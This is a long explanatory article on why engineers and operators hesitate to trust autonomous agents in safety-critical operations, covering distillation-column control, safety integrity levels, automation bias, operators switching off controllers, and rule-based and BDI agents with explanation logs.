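# Trust in autonomous agents for safety-critical operations: rule-based logic, explainable machine learning and testing

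## Agents, rules and learned models in physical operations

Chemical plants, air traffic control and other physical operations now use software agents, which are programs that read the state of an operation and recommend or take actions over time. People write a rule-based agent's decisions by hand, as conditions and actions. A learned model gets its behaviour by fitting to recorded data or by trial and error in a simulator, and nobody has written down what it will do in a given state. The engineers responsible for the outcome are often unwilling to rely on such software, and they disagree with researchers and with one another about what would justify relying on it.

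### Who and what controls a plant

A distillation tower separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Feed enters partway up, steam heats the liquid at the base, and the lighter components rise as vapour while the heavier ones collect at the bottom. The level of the bottom liquid must stay within a range, because the heater runs dry if it drops too far and the column floods if it rises too far. Neve's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* describes the March 2005 accident at the Texas City refinery, where a tower overfilled with hydrocarbons and the explosion killed 15 workers. Smaller disturbances are part of normal operation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, lists changes in temperature, feed composition and heat among those that affect a continuously running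 column.

Sensors measure the level, the temperatures and the flows, and valves change them. Between sensor and valve sits a simple feedback controller, usually of the PID type (proportional, integral, derivative). It takes the error e, the gap between the wanted level and the measured one, and computes a valve position u:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The Kp term responds to the present error, the Ki term to the accumulated error, and the Kd term to how fast the error is changing. Engineers set the three constants. A PID loop uses one measurement to adjust one valve. This is a limitation in a tower, where changing the steam flow affects both the level and the purity of the product. Many plants therefore add advanced process control on top of the PID loops. The most common form, model-predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the process. At each step, it forecasts the effects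 of possible moves over the coming minutes or hours, selects the best sequence for several valves together, makes the first move and recalculates.

All this runs in or alongside the distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and screens through which operators monitor and control the plant. An alarm sounds when a measurement leaves its normal range and an operator needs to respond. An interlock uses fixed logic, normally in separate hardware, to shut off the steam or stop the feed automatically once a measurement crosses a limit.

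*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the automation supplier ABB, distinguishes plant operators from process and automation engineers. Operators must respond quickly to short-term problems and their expertise depends heavily on experience of the particular plant, while the engineers have stronger theoretical training and usually more time. The paper also describes a contradiction in plant automation, which nearly runs the plant during stable production but offers little help during start-up, shutdown or upsets, when operators could most use it.

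Engineers call the defences against an accident protection layers. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industry, covers how to allocate safety functions among those layers and sets separate requirements for the ordinary control system when it counts as one of them. A white paper from ABB calculates the likelihood that a distillation column ruptures and burns, given two different causes. If loss of cooling water starts the accident, the likelihood is 10⁻⁷, the product of five factors of 0.1 and a factor of 0.01 for the pressure relief valve. If a fault in the steam control loop starts it, the likelihood rises tenfold to 10⁻⁶, because the control system cannot count as a defence against an accident that its own fault caused, which removes one factor of 0.1. Adding an interlock that fails once in a hundred demands lowers this second figure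 to 10⁻⁸. The same reasoning applies to any agent that moves the steam valve. Its errors are possible causes of an accident, and the layers beneath it have to be good enough to catch them.

### The same decision as a rule and as a network

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places AI on the Purdue model, a standard scheme of plant networks. The model's levels run from field devices (0) through local controllers (1), the DCS and operator screens (2) and site-wide supervision (3) to business systems (4 and 5). Predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. An agent for the tower would most naturally sit at about level 2, where it would read the same measurements as the operator and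 either suggest a valve position or set one.

Suppose the base level stands at 42 per cent, against a target of 50, and is falling. Less steam means less boiling, so more liquid stays in the base, and closing the steam valve a little is a sensible move. As a rule:

```
IF   the base level is below 45 %
AND  it has fallen for two minutes
THEN close the steam valve by 5 points
```

An engineer can read the threshold, the waiting time and the size of the move, and can question each of them. The engineer can also see that the rule has no condition on product purity and no check on the level sensor. Without that check, if the sensor sticks at 50 per cent, the valve will stay where it is while the tower empties.

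Now let a small neural network decide. It takes six measurements as a list of numbers x (say level, rate of change of level, feed flow, feed temperature, steam flow and outdoor temperature) and computes a valve movement Δv:

Δv = w·tanh(W₂·tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + c

The function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and training sets all the numbers on the right-hand side except those in x. With two layers of 64 units, the network has 4,673 adjustable numbers. For the state just described, it returns Δv = −5.0, the same move as the rule.

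The engineer can read the six inputs, the output and all 4,673 of the network's numbers. But none of them stands for "the level is low", and reading them won't tell her the level at which the network would have left the valve alone. To find that level, she has to run the network repeatedly, holding five inputs fixed and varying the sixth. The result applies only to those five fixed values, and testing every combination of 20 values per input would take 64 million runs. The rule and the network are both policies, meaning mappings from the observed state to an action, but she can check only the rule by reading it.

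The network's advantage is that training can adjust it to all six measurements at once, including combinations for which nobody thought to write a rule. Neve believes that a model of this general sort, tracking heat and mass in real time, could have detected at Texas City that the level indicators disagreed with the amount of liquid in the tower. Neve is judging with hindsight, but the three-line rule does leave this kind of gap.

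### Advising, acting and learning

In advisory mode, the agent shows a recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. In closed-loop mode, the agent's output goes directly to the equipment. Engineers can also run an agent in shadow mode, where it computes decisions on live data and nobody acts on them. An agent can move from one mode to another. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan entered a learned agent's valve settings by hand before the agent controlled the valves directly.

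In advisory mode, the operator can accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one, so the result depends as much on the operator's judgement as on the model's output. In closed loop, the model's output takes effect without an operator's approval, and CISA and its partners urge caution because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Kotriwala and colleagues expected in 2021 that machine learning in process plants would mostly be advisory, with humans remaining responsible for decisions.

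It also matters whether an agent keeps learning after installation. Engineers can train an agent once, freeze its parameters and install it, so that the policy they tested is the policy that runs. But when a heat exchanger fouls or the company buys a different feedstock, the model receives data unlike its training data and becomes less accurate, an effect known as model drift. An agent that keeps learning from the plant can adapt to such changes, but the policy it runs is then no longer the one that was tested. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software reliability, treats ordinary software that has been changed after a failure as a new item, not a repaired old one. By the same logic, each update of a learning agent would restart its record from zero. A middle course is to retrain offline and install each new version as a replacement.

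Agents built on large language models, by contrast, take in and produce text. To do anything beyond writing, such an agent composes a request that other software carries out, for instance to fetch last night's readings or open a work order. Developers call this tool use. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes the current industrial versions as coordinating work around the equipment by checking stock, assigning technicians and recommending steps, but not running the machines. The same question can also get different answers, because developers usually build randomness into the output.

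A valve-control network with frozen weights makes the same move every time it receives the same measurements, unless its designers add variation. Neve's objection that modern AI is probabilistic, while shutdowns, interlocks and PID loops must be deterministic, therefore applies better to language models than to such a network. But an engineer cannot tell, without running the network, what move it will make in a state nobody has tried. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions in a plant, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information.

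### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the agent's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, so a questionnaire about trust can wrongly predict what an operator will do. An operator who trusts the agent on the tower may still work the valve by hand because there is no time to switch the agent on, and one who doubts it may accept every move it proposes because six alarms are sounding elsewhere.

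Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also consider resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions. An operator whose confidence hardly changes when the tower goes from steady running to start-up has trust with poor resolution. One who trusts the agent to control the level but not product purity has specific trust. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit these could have brought.

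Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for such cases in 1997. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. In a hypothetical plant, a leak occurs in one shift in a thousand, and a detector catches 99 per cent of leaks but raises a false alarm in one per cent of the shifts without a leak. About ten in eleven of its alarms are false, so an operator who learns to ignore the detector is responding reasonably, even though its error rates are low.

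Abuse, their remaining term, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a problem that appears in the control room may have begun during design.

### How rare a dangerous failure must be

Engineers rate safety functions on a numerical scale that does not depend on anyone's attitude. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of permitted dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if the function does not protect people when it should. The scale has two versions. For a function that may sit idle for years, such as an interlock, it uses the probability of failure when a demand comes. It uses dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or on frequent demand. The testing company Intertek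 (2026) and the chapter on software reliability both reproduce the tables of the 2010 edition, and their figures agree.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or high demand) | Equivalent: one failure in | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
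| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The figures in years are the hourly rates converted for a function that runs continuously. Even SIL 1, the weakest level, allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The lower edge of the SIL 4 band, one dangerous failure per billion hours, is the lowest rate the standard allows anyone to claim.

A SIL is assigned to a safety function, such as cutting the steam at high pressure, rather than to software itself. On the tower, the interlock would normally have a SIL and the agent would not. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

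A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, so IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, never random. Engineers can still estimate a failure rate, because the inputs come from a plant that nobody can fully predict and failures therefore occur irregularly. This holds for a frozen neural network as much as for a hand-written program.

### Five proposals

People disagree about what would justify letting an agent control equipment such as a steam valve. Defenders of rule-based agents say engineers should rely on rules whose conditions and actions they can read, test and correct line by line. Researchers in explainable AI would keep a learned model even if it is opaque, and use a separate method to explain each decision afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Critics of that approach prefer an interpretable model, which is a learned model small or structured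 enough for a person to follow its actual computation. Advocates of testing give more weight to a record of good performance in simulation, in shadow mode and then under supervision than to understanding the mechanism. Others would base the case for safety on limits placed around a learned agent rather than on the agent itself. The agent could optimise only within those limits, which would be enforced by fixed rules, interlocks and runtime monitors (separate components that check the agent's actions and can block or replace them).

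## Why engineers and operators hesitate

Researchers have studied this reluctance mostly by interviewing and observing small groups, and individual engineers have described it in the trade press. Four reasons recur: the person using the agent will have to answer for the outcome, there is too little time to check a recommendation before acting on it, the agent does things a competent colleague would not, and there is no accepted procedure for deciding that the agent is fit for use. Solving one of these problems may not solve another. For example, a clear explanation of an odd action does not make the operator any less responsible for the result.

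### Answering for the outcome

Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, said in May 2026 that an operator who sees something and cannot explain it is "obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. He was speaking of AI advisers, which recommend moves or answer questions about what a controller is doing. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* reports the remark, which he made to a journalist at a software vendor's conference. He was giving an engineer's view of an operator's duty, and we can't tell from it how often operators turn these advisers off.

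Switching off the controller can also be safer for the operator personally. Suppose a recommended move saves the plant €200 when it is right and costs €1 million when it is wrong. On average, the plant gains from accepting such moves as long as fewer than about one in 5,000 is wrong. The operator receives none of the €200 but has to answer for the €1 million loss, so an operator who considered only their own interests would accept no error rate above zero. In practice, operators also have reasons to accept the moves, since a good controller saves them work and a manager may ask why it is off. Still, a record of good average performance could satisfy the plant's owner without convincing the operator.

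In *Process industry disrupted*, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink studied two plants between 2019 and 2021, mostly by video call because of the pandemic. A chemical plant was considering an advisory data-analysis tool that was still in development, and a pharmaceutical plant had recently installed another advisory tool. The researchers interviewed six employees at each plant, sat in on meetings and toured the sites with operators who carried a tablet. Managers at four of the six companies they approached declined the study as too academic or too exploratory, so the two plants may be unusually open to such questions. A manager at the chemical plant expected new technology to leave fewer people on each shift, and spoke of a fear of being solely responsible for the factory with only three workers present.

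Engineers at the chip maker Infineon also raised the question of responsibility when Mević and Krivić interviewed them for *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*. The two researchers interviewed four engineers for about 15 minutes each, and Mević is affiliated with the company. They discussed virtual metrology, in which a learned model predicts a property such as film thickness from machine data, so that nobody has to measure it. The engineers agreed that nobody can hold the software accountable for a wrong prediction, and they wanted management to decide, before the model went into use, who would be responsible. Mević and Krivić conclude that an explanation on a screen cannot settle who is responsible, because accountability depends on how the organisation assigns it.

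Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) write in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and must explain failures to tenants or regulators. Flickering lights or swings in temperature can damage trust so much that operators disable the system even after the fault has been fixed. The paper reports experience from two research projects and does not claim to be a formal study. Since failures in buildings are rarely dangerous, this experience suggests that people will disable a system they distrust even when nobody's life depends on it.

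Software vendors make the same argument. Control Global's *Industrial AI won't get adopted until engineers can verify it* summarises the view of Mark Derbecker, a co-founder of Seeq, which sells software for analysing plant data. He argues that process engineers bypass or double-check AI that does not show how it reached its answer, because they are accountable for what happens. This is a vendor's opinion rather than a survey result.

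### Checking a recommendation in the time available

When a unit that has run well for months begins to underperform, a heat exchanger may be restricting it, an instrument may be starting to plug, or the feed quality may have changed. Ashcraft gives these examples and points out that changing something without investigating has different downstream consequences in each case. An adviser can rank the available moves by profit in seconds, but to judge the ranking, the operator has to find out which cause is responsible, and that may mean sending someone to look at the equipment.

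A senior operator at the pharmaceutical plant said he had too little time for the new tool, which needed a second screen that he could not watch for eight hours on top of the regular one. He used to log in every day to go through its alarms, then did so less and less, and by the time of the interview his colleagues had stopped altogether. Yet the tool had once helped him fix a problem quickly, by emailing him that the acidity in a bioreactor was drifting before the regular monitoring showed anything. He asked for a large screen with an overview. He also complained that the purpose of some alarms was unclear, and the plant's head of data analytics said that models often flagged a process as needing attention without showing the reason. These operators gave up the tool partly because it was opaque and partly because they could not fit its use into a shift.

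Engineers usually have more time than operators, as Kotriwala and colleagues observed, and this affects who gets a new tool. At the chemical plant, managers and a senior technologist agreed that the tool was too immature for the control room. The technologist would use it to work out why a batch had underperformed, and could pass on concrete suggestions the next morning. The plant manager said that operators who had deliberately raised a temperature would not want a notification about it every half hour, and that they had a healthy aversion to technology that isn't transparent. He was speaking for the operators, whom nobody had invited to the meeting, although the researcher developing the tool had asked for them to attend.

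Mević and Krivić found that engineers at Infineon who keep the daily process running differ from those who develop new process recipes.

| | Process engineers | Development engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is wrong now, and where should I look? | How does the model reach its predictions, and can I trust it in unusual cases? |
| Information they want | Which inputs the model uses, whether these are within limits, and whether it has registered maintenance or a change of product | The basic workings of the algorithm, its confidence, how much data it has, and what would happen if a parameter changed |
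| What would build trust | Scheduled validation runs, alerts at safety limits, and notices that the model needs re-verification | A long period of running in parallel with existing procedures, under varied conditions |

Each column is based on the answers of only two people. All four engineers called explainability essential, but the interviewer had asked whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions, and few engineers would say no. It is more informative that none of them asked for scores showing how much each input contributed to a prediction, which is what post-hoc explanation methods usually produce. One participant suggested that several years of correct predictions could establish confidence in a black box. These answers are also only preferences, and experiments on explanations are needed to find out whether people make better decisions when they get what they ask for.

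No display can give operators all the time they need to check a computer's decisions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

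### Moves a colleague would not make

One way to judge whether a controller's decision looks acceptable is to compare it with what an experienced operator would have done. This works badly when the decision is correct but unfamiliar. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, give an example from a paper machine, where steam dries the paper in successive sections. The steam pressure in section 4 controls the moisture at the size press, partway along the machine, and the pressure in section 5 controls the moisture at the reel, where the finished paper is wound. A disturbance pushes the moisture off target at both points.

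With two separate loops, the first brings the size press back to its moisture target, while the second raises its steam pressure to the upper limit and the reel stays off target. A model-predictive controller handles both together. Once section 5 has reached its limit, the controller lets the moisture at the size press fall below target, because drier paper entering the last section brings the reel closer to where it should be. An operator used to single loops may think the controller has overreacted and dried the paper too much. Forbes and colleagues, who work at Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, base this on experience and did not test it on operators. They add that a system with more than two inputs and two outputs is much harder to understand or explain. According to O'Connor and Gopaluni's *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive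 Controllers*, the engineers as well as the operators who maintain these controllers often have to interpret the solution of an optimisation problem to understand why a valve moved.

A surprising recommendation can also be wrong. One manager at the chemical plant recalled that earlier data analyses there had conflicted with what was physically possible. He said the useful ones tended to offer only marginal adjustments, such as a few degrees of temperature, that anyone familiar with the process could have suggested. Operators in the control room may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar move is right until the process responds. According to the refining trade magazine PTQ (2025), the refinery company Big West dealt with this by starting its AI controller with a fairly simple model on a single tower, where the staff could follow the moves intuitively.

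Air traffic controllers already work with software that is often wrong, and some have learned where it goes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and spoke with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The controllers' current tools predict conflicts, cases where two aircraft may come too close. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool displayed were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another said that about 90 per cent of what a tool does is "spot on" and that he was careful in situations where it had caught him out before. Colleagues share this knowledge, and different watches (groups that share a shift pattern) use the same equipment differently.

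Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge the contours of trust, and argue that an AI tool could be useful without being perfect if controllers learned its strengths and weaknesses too. However, none of the tools they observed was an AI agent, and their study is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing such agents for air traffic control. Their account also implies, though they did not test this, that controllers could struggle to keep up with an agent that engineers retrain every few months, because its weaknesses may change and learning them takes experience.

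Controllers also judge each other on more than keeping aircraft apart. A controller who hands over an aircraft at a different heading or level from the one agreed with the next sector is controlling badly, even if no other aircraft is near. Good controlling also means giving few instructions, which reduces the workload of both controller and pilot. An agent could therefore keep every aircraft safely separated and still seem incompetent to controllers. The controllers who assessed the experimental agents Hawk and Falcon could comment on this.

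### No accepted way to qualify an agent

An engineer who trusts an autonomous agent still has to justify installing it to other people. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (IChemE, 2024) summarises a roundtable that the Institution of Chemical Engineers held in October 2024. Attendees said the UK had no regulatory framework for judging how safe a particular AI system would be in plant control. They thought ISO 42001 was promising, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not set a threshold that a controller must meet.

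Attendees also described a stopgap, which was to include the AI developer in a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, the flow were too high or the temperature too low. With an agent on the steam valve, the team would also have to ask what the agent would do in each case, and often only the developer could find out. The attendees doubted that developers could give this much attention to every installation. IChemE does not say how many people took part or who held which view, so it is unclear how many practitioners see the gap.

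Companies that write software with AI also find it hard to meet safety requirements when a tool's output varies. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about tools built on language models. One company in a safety-regulated field had built an experimental set of agents that broke down malfunction scenarios and assessed their severity. Safety-related use required documented limits on the agents' behaviour, which the company could not provide because their output varied. One participant said that people in such fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it in daily work. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026), which draws on focus groups with ten senior experts from four companies, also treats variation between runs and between model versions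 as an obstacle to certification.

These interviews were with software developers, and only some of what they said applies to a plant. Variation between runs is not an objection to a valve-control network with frozen weights, but the lack of an agreed test for acceptable behaviour is. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues report that automated tests found particular faults in generated code but could not establish that the code did what its developers intended, which left human review as the final check. Likewise, a frozen network can pass every test engineers think of and still take a bad action in a state they did not try.

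None of these interviews included safety assessors, who must accept or reject the case for a system before it runs. Their position probably differs from that of operators, who have minutes to judge only the situation on the screen. Assessors may have weeks to study the evidence and can ask the developer for more, but they have to judge situations that have not happened yet. An explanation of a single decision could therefore help an operator a good deal but be almost useless to an assessor.

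### Operators switched off earlier automation too

Operators' hesitation did not begin with neural networks. In 2015, Forbes and colleagues warned that operators may switch off a model-predictive controller (MPC) each time they do not understand its actions, and possibly leave it off for the rest of the shift. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, mention "numerous reported instances" of operators doing so but give no count.

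The closest measure of this hesitation is the share of time that advanced controllers run. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older article, cites a Shell survey with an average of 86 per cent and a study by the consultancy Solomon that found 77 per cent at ethylene plants, which means the average controller there was off for the equivalent of 84 days a year. Neither figure separates controllers that operators distrusted from those that had broken down or were awaiting maintenance, so distrust accounts for an unknown part of the time off.

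In *Switching off*, Howard Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, lists the causes of hesitation he has met. Many are real faults, including a missing constraint that operators care about, a model that no longer matches the process, wrong tuning, and an optimiser aimed at the wrong target. Control Global (2007) reports, for example, that a predictive controller went into service on the crude unit at the Mandan refinery in North Dakota in 2001 and ran for about a year, until changes in the distillation section made its models wrong. The operators then turned most of it off. Their trust was well calibrated, because they stopped relying on the controller when it became worse.

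Boder also describes cases where nothing was wrong with the controller. Some operators had missed the training, and he considers it reasonable for them to switch off a system nobody has explained to them. Others preferred to run the unit by hand. Most often, he has seen operators gradually tighten the limits within which the controller may move each valve. At one refinery, they had narrowed the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had almost no room to act, and had eventually switched it off. A controller with such narrow limits still counts as running, so uptime figures may overstate how much operators rely on these systems. A few sites respond by locking the limits and leaving operators only an on-off switch and some essential settings. Boder notes that this forces engineers to fix the real problem when a controller is off, but may prevent good operators from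 using their judgement.

Engineers had fitted these controllers' models to plant tests and could look up how strongly each valve was supposed to affect each measurement, so the controllers were hardly black boxes in the sense people use for neural networks. But Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed the work of operators who supervised predictive controllers, found that their displays relied on tables of numbers, and designed a decision-support system to help them. A model that its designer can read may therefore be opaque to the operator on shift, and the same could be true of several hundred interacting hand-written rules. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's predicted path for the process and which limit is keeping a variable off target, and discussing examples of unexpected but correct moves with them.

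### Trusting too much

Forbes and colleagues also warn of the opposite outcome, in which an operator leaves all responsibility to the controller and blames it for every problem. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators who worked on the same type of unit. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, one of them realised that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted its model by hand to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could not explain a cut in feed on her unit, except to say that the advanced control had done it. Another operator told Strobhar that advanced control "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". Strobhar says that operators became rusty as their processes moved to autopilot.

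Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this should be expected. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Manual skill deteriorates without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at manual control. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than normal running. The operator also has to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, and an emergency doesn't allow time for that. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs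 a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) apply the same reasoning to modern drug production. They add a newer complication, which is that an operator called in during a failure may be unable to tell whether the system has malfunctioned or been hacked.

Loss of skill takes years, but people can over-rely on an aid the first time they use it. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid despite contradictory evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in a 1999 experiment with students on a simulated flight task. All the students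 had instruments that were always right, and some also had an aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Some of those with it followed its wrong recommendations even though the instruments showed the correct readings.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. This bias weakens the common safeguard of keeping an agent in advisory mode. An operator's approval protects the plant only if the operator would notice a bad recommendation, and that becomes less likely after several hundred good ones.

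Ashcraft worries that AI advisers appeal most to inexperienced operators, who may carry out a recommendation without understanding the condition behind it. Chemical Processing cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that about a fifth of the chemical industry's workforce will retire by 2030, which will leave more of the work to inexperienced operators. An engineer at the chemical plant that Vegter and colleagues studied said that only four or five of its 30 operators really understood the process, and that operators at the control panel should not change anything unless something stops or looks abnormal. Operators who work that way would, on Bainbridge's account, get little practice before they had to step in.

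## The case for rule-based agents

Defenders of rule-based agents argue that the engineer who has to answer for the outcome can read each rule before the agent goes into service and reject a bad one. After a failure, the engineer can use a log to find which rule acted on which readings, then correct that rule without changing the others. A neural network has no separate rules to correct in this way, and engineers who retrained one to remove a damaging action couldn't be sure that they had left all its other actions unchanged.

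Rules also have practical advantages, according to De Gasperis and Facchini's *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approaches in Industrial Monitoring*. Handwritten rules need no record of past failures, which suits industries where failures are too rare to train a model on. They respond the same way every time in situations their writers anticipated, and they run on the modest controllers that plants already own. The paper reviews other people's work on monitoring and alarms, so it is better evidence of why companies choose rules than of how well the rules perform.

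### From an expert's knowledge to a set of rules

De Gasperis and Facchini describe a process expert and a knowledge engineer (a specialist in turning expertise into software) writing the rules together, using physical laws, manufacturers' manuals and experience. On the distillation tower, the knowledge engineer might ask an operator what she does when the base level drops, then go through some past shifts with her and ask what would have changed her mind. Her first answer will probably be incomplete, because people leave out what they take for granted. She may say "I close the steam valve a little" without adding "unless we're starting up or I don't believe the gauge". Developers call the difficulty of getting such knowledge out of people the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

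Suppose the two of them end up with these rules:

```
R1  IF   the two level gauges differ by more than 5 points
    THEN leave the steam valve alone and call the operator

R2  IF   the level is below 45 % AND it has fallen for two minutes
    THEN close the steam valve by 5 points

R3  IF   the bottom product contains too much of the lighter component
    THEN open the steam valve by 3 points
```

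Sometimes the conditions of R2 and R3 are both met, and the two rules require opposite moves. Averaging the moves would close the valve by one point, which serves neither purpose. The program therefore needs conflict resolution, a fixed way to choose between rules whose conditions are all met. The simplest method is a priority order. R1 comes first because R2 is useless with a bad gauge, and R2 comes before R3 because a heater that runs dry is dangerous, while impure product only costs money. Other programs choose the rule with the most specific conditions, or the one whose conditions became true most recently. A reviewer will find those methods harder to follow because the choice depends on the wording of the rules or the order of events.

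The agent also writes a log:

```
02:14  level 42 %, falling; gauges agree; lighter component too high
       conditions met:  R2, R3
       acted on:        R2 (ranks above R3)
```

If the night's product is spoiled, an engineer can see that R3 applied and that R2 overrode it. The process engineers can then discuss whether to add a rule for nights when both apply, without needing a software specialist. Developers have also built an air traffic control agent, Hawk, from rules.

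### Agents with goals and plans

A flat list of rules becomes awkward when a task takes many steps, so many developers then use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines beliefs as the agent's possibly incorrect information about itself and its surroundings, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. The names come from human psychology, but in the program all three are stored statements that an engineer can print out. As with rules, people write the agent's plans. A plan resembles a rule with a longer THEN part, and has a triggering event, a condition for using it and a sequence of steps.

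Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply this design to a wheeled rover in a store of low-level radioactive waste. The rover takes radiation readings at a series of waypoints and must keep a set distance from the steel drums. A BDI agent decides where the rover goes next, and learned models do only narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. A second program, the Explainer, records all the sensor data and every decision.

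If the rover's sensors indicate an obstacle on the way from waypoint A to waypoint B and it goes to C, the operator can ask why it went to C instead of B. The Explainer looks up the change of plan, the belief that triggered it and the rule against collisions, and builds an answer from these. It could add a picture so that the operator can check whether there is an obstacle. A nuclear inspector can also ask about something that has not happened, such as why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The Explainer then has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and reports the condition that blocked it. Inspectors could ask such questions in a simulation before the rover enters the store.

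Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this system, so there are no results to judge. The log would show that the rover turned away because of a belief about an obstacle, but if a learned vision model had produced that belief by misclassifying a shadow as a drum, the plans would not explain the error.

A log contains far more than a reader wants, and *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, notes that not every belief or goal in it helps explain an action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a procedure for selecting what to include. It arranges the agent's options as a tree, with goals at the top, alternative ways to reach them below, and actions at the bottom. To explain an action, the program goes up the tree from that action and collects the goals it served, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled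 out alternatives, and the preferences that decided between the remaining alternatives. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program discards whatever the two options have in common. This leaves two parts, that the agent's own card was available and that it prefers to use its own.

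Such explanations use the same tree that produced the action, so they accurately reflect how the agent chose it, but they did not clearly help the people who read them. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 adults recruited online, not selected as engineers or operators, about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Shorter explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither produced significantly more than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those given none. These results are evidence against the idea that a readable log will by itself make users trust an agent. They are less relevant to an engineer investigating a failure, who has more time and a stronger reason to read all six parts.

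### Searching for a forbidden state

Model checking depends much less on a person thinking of the right case than reading the rules or the log does. A model checker is a program that works through every state a system can reach and looks for any the designers have forbidden.

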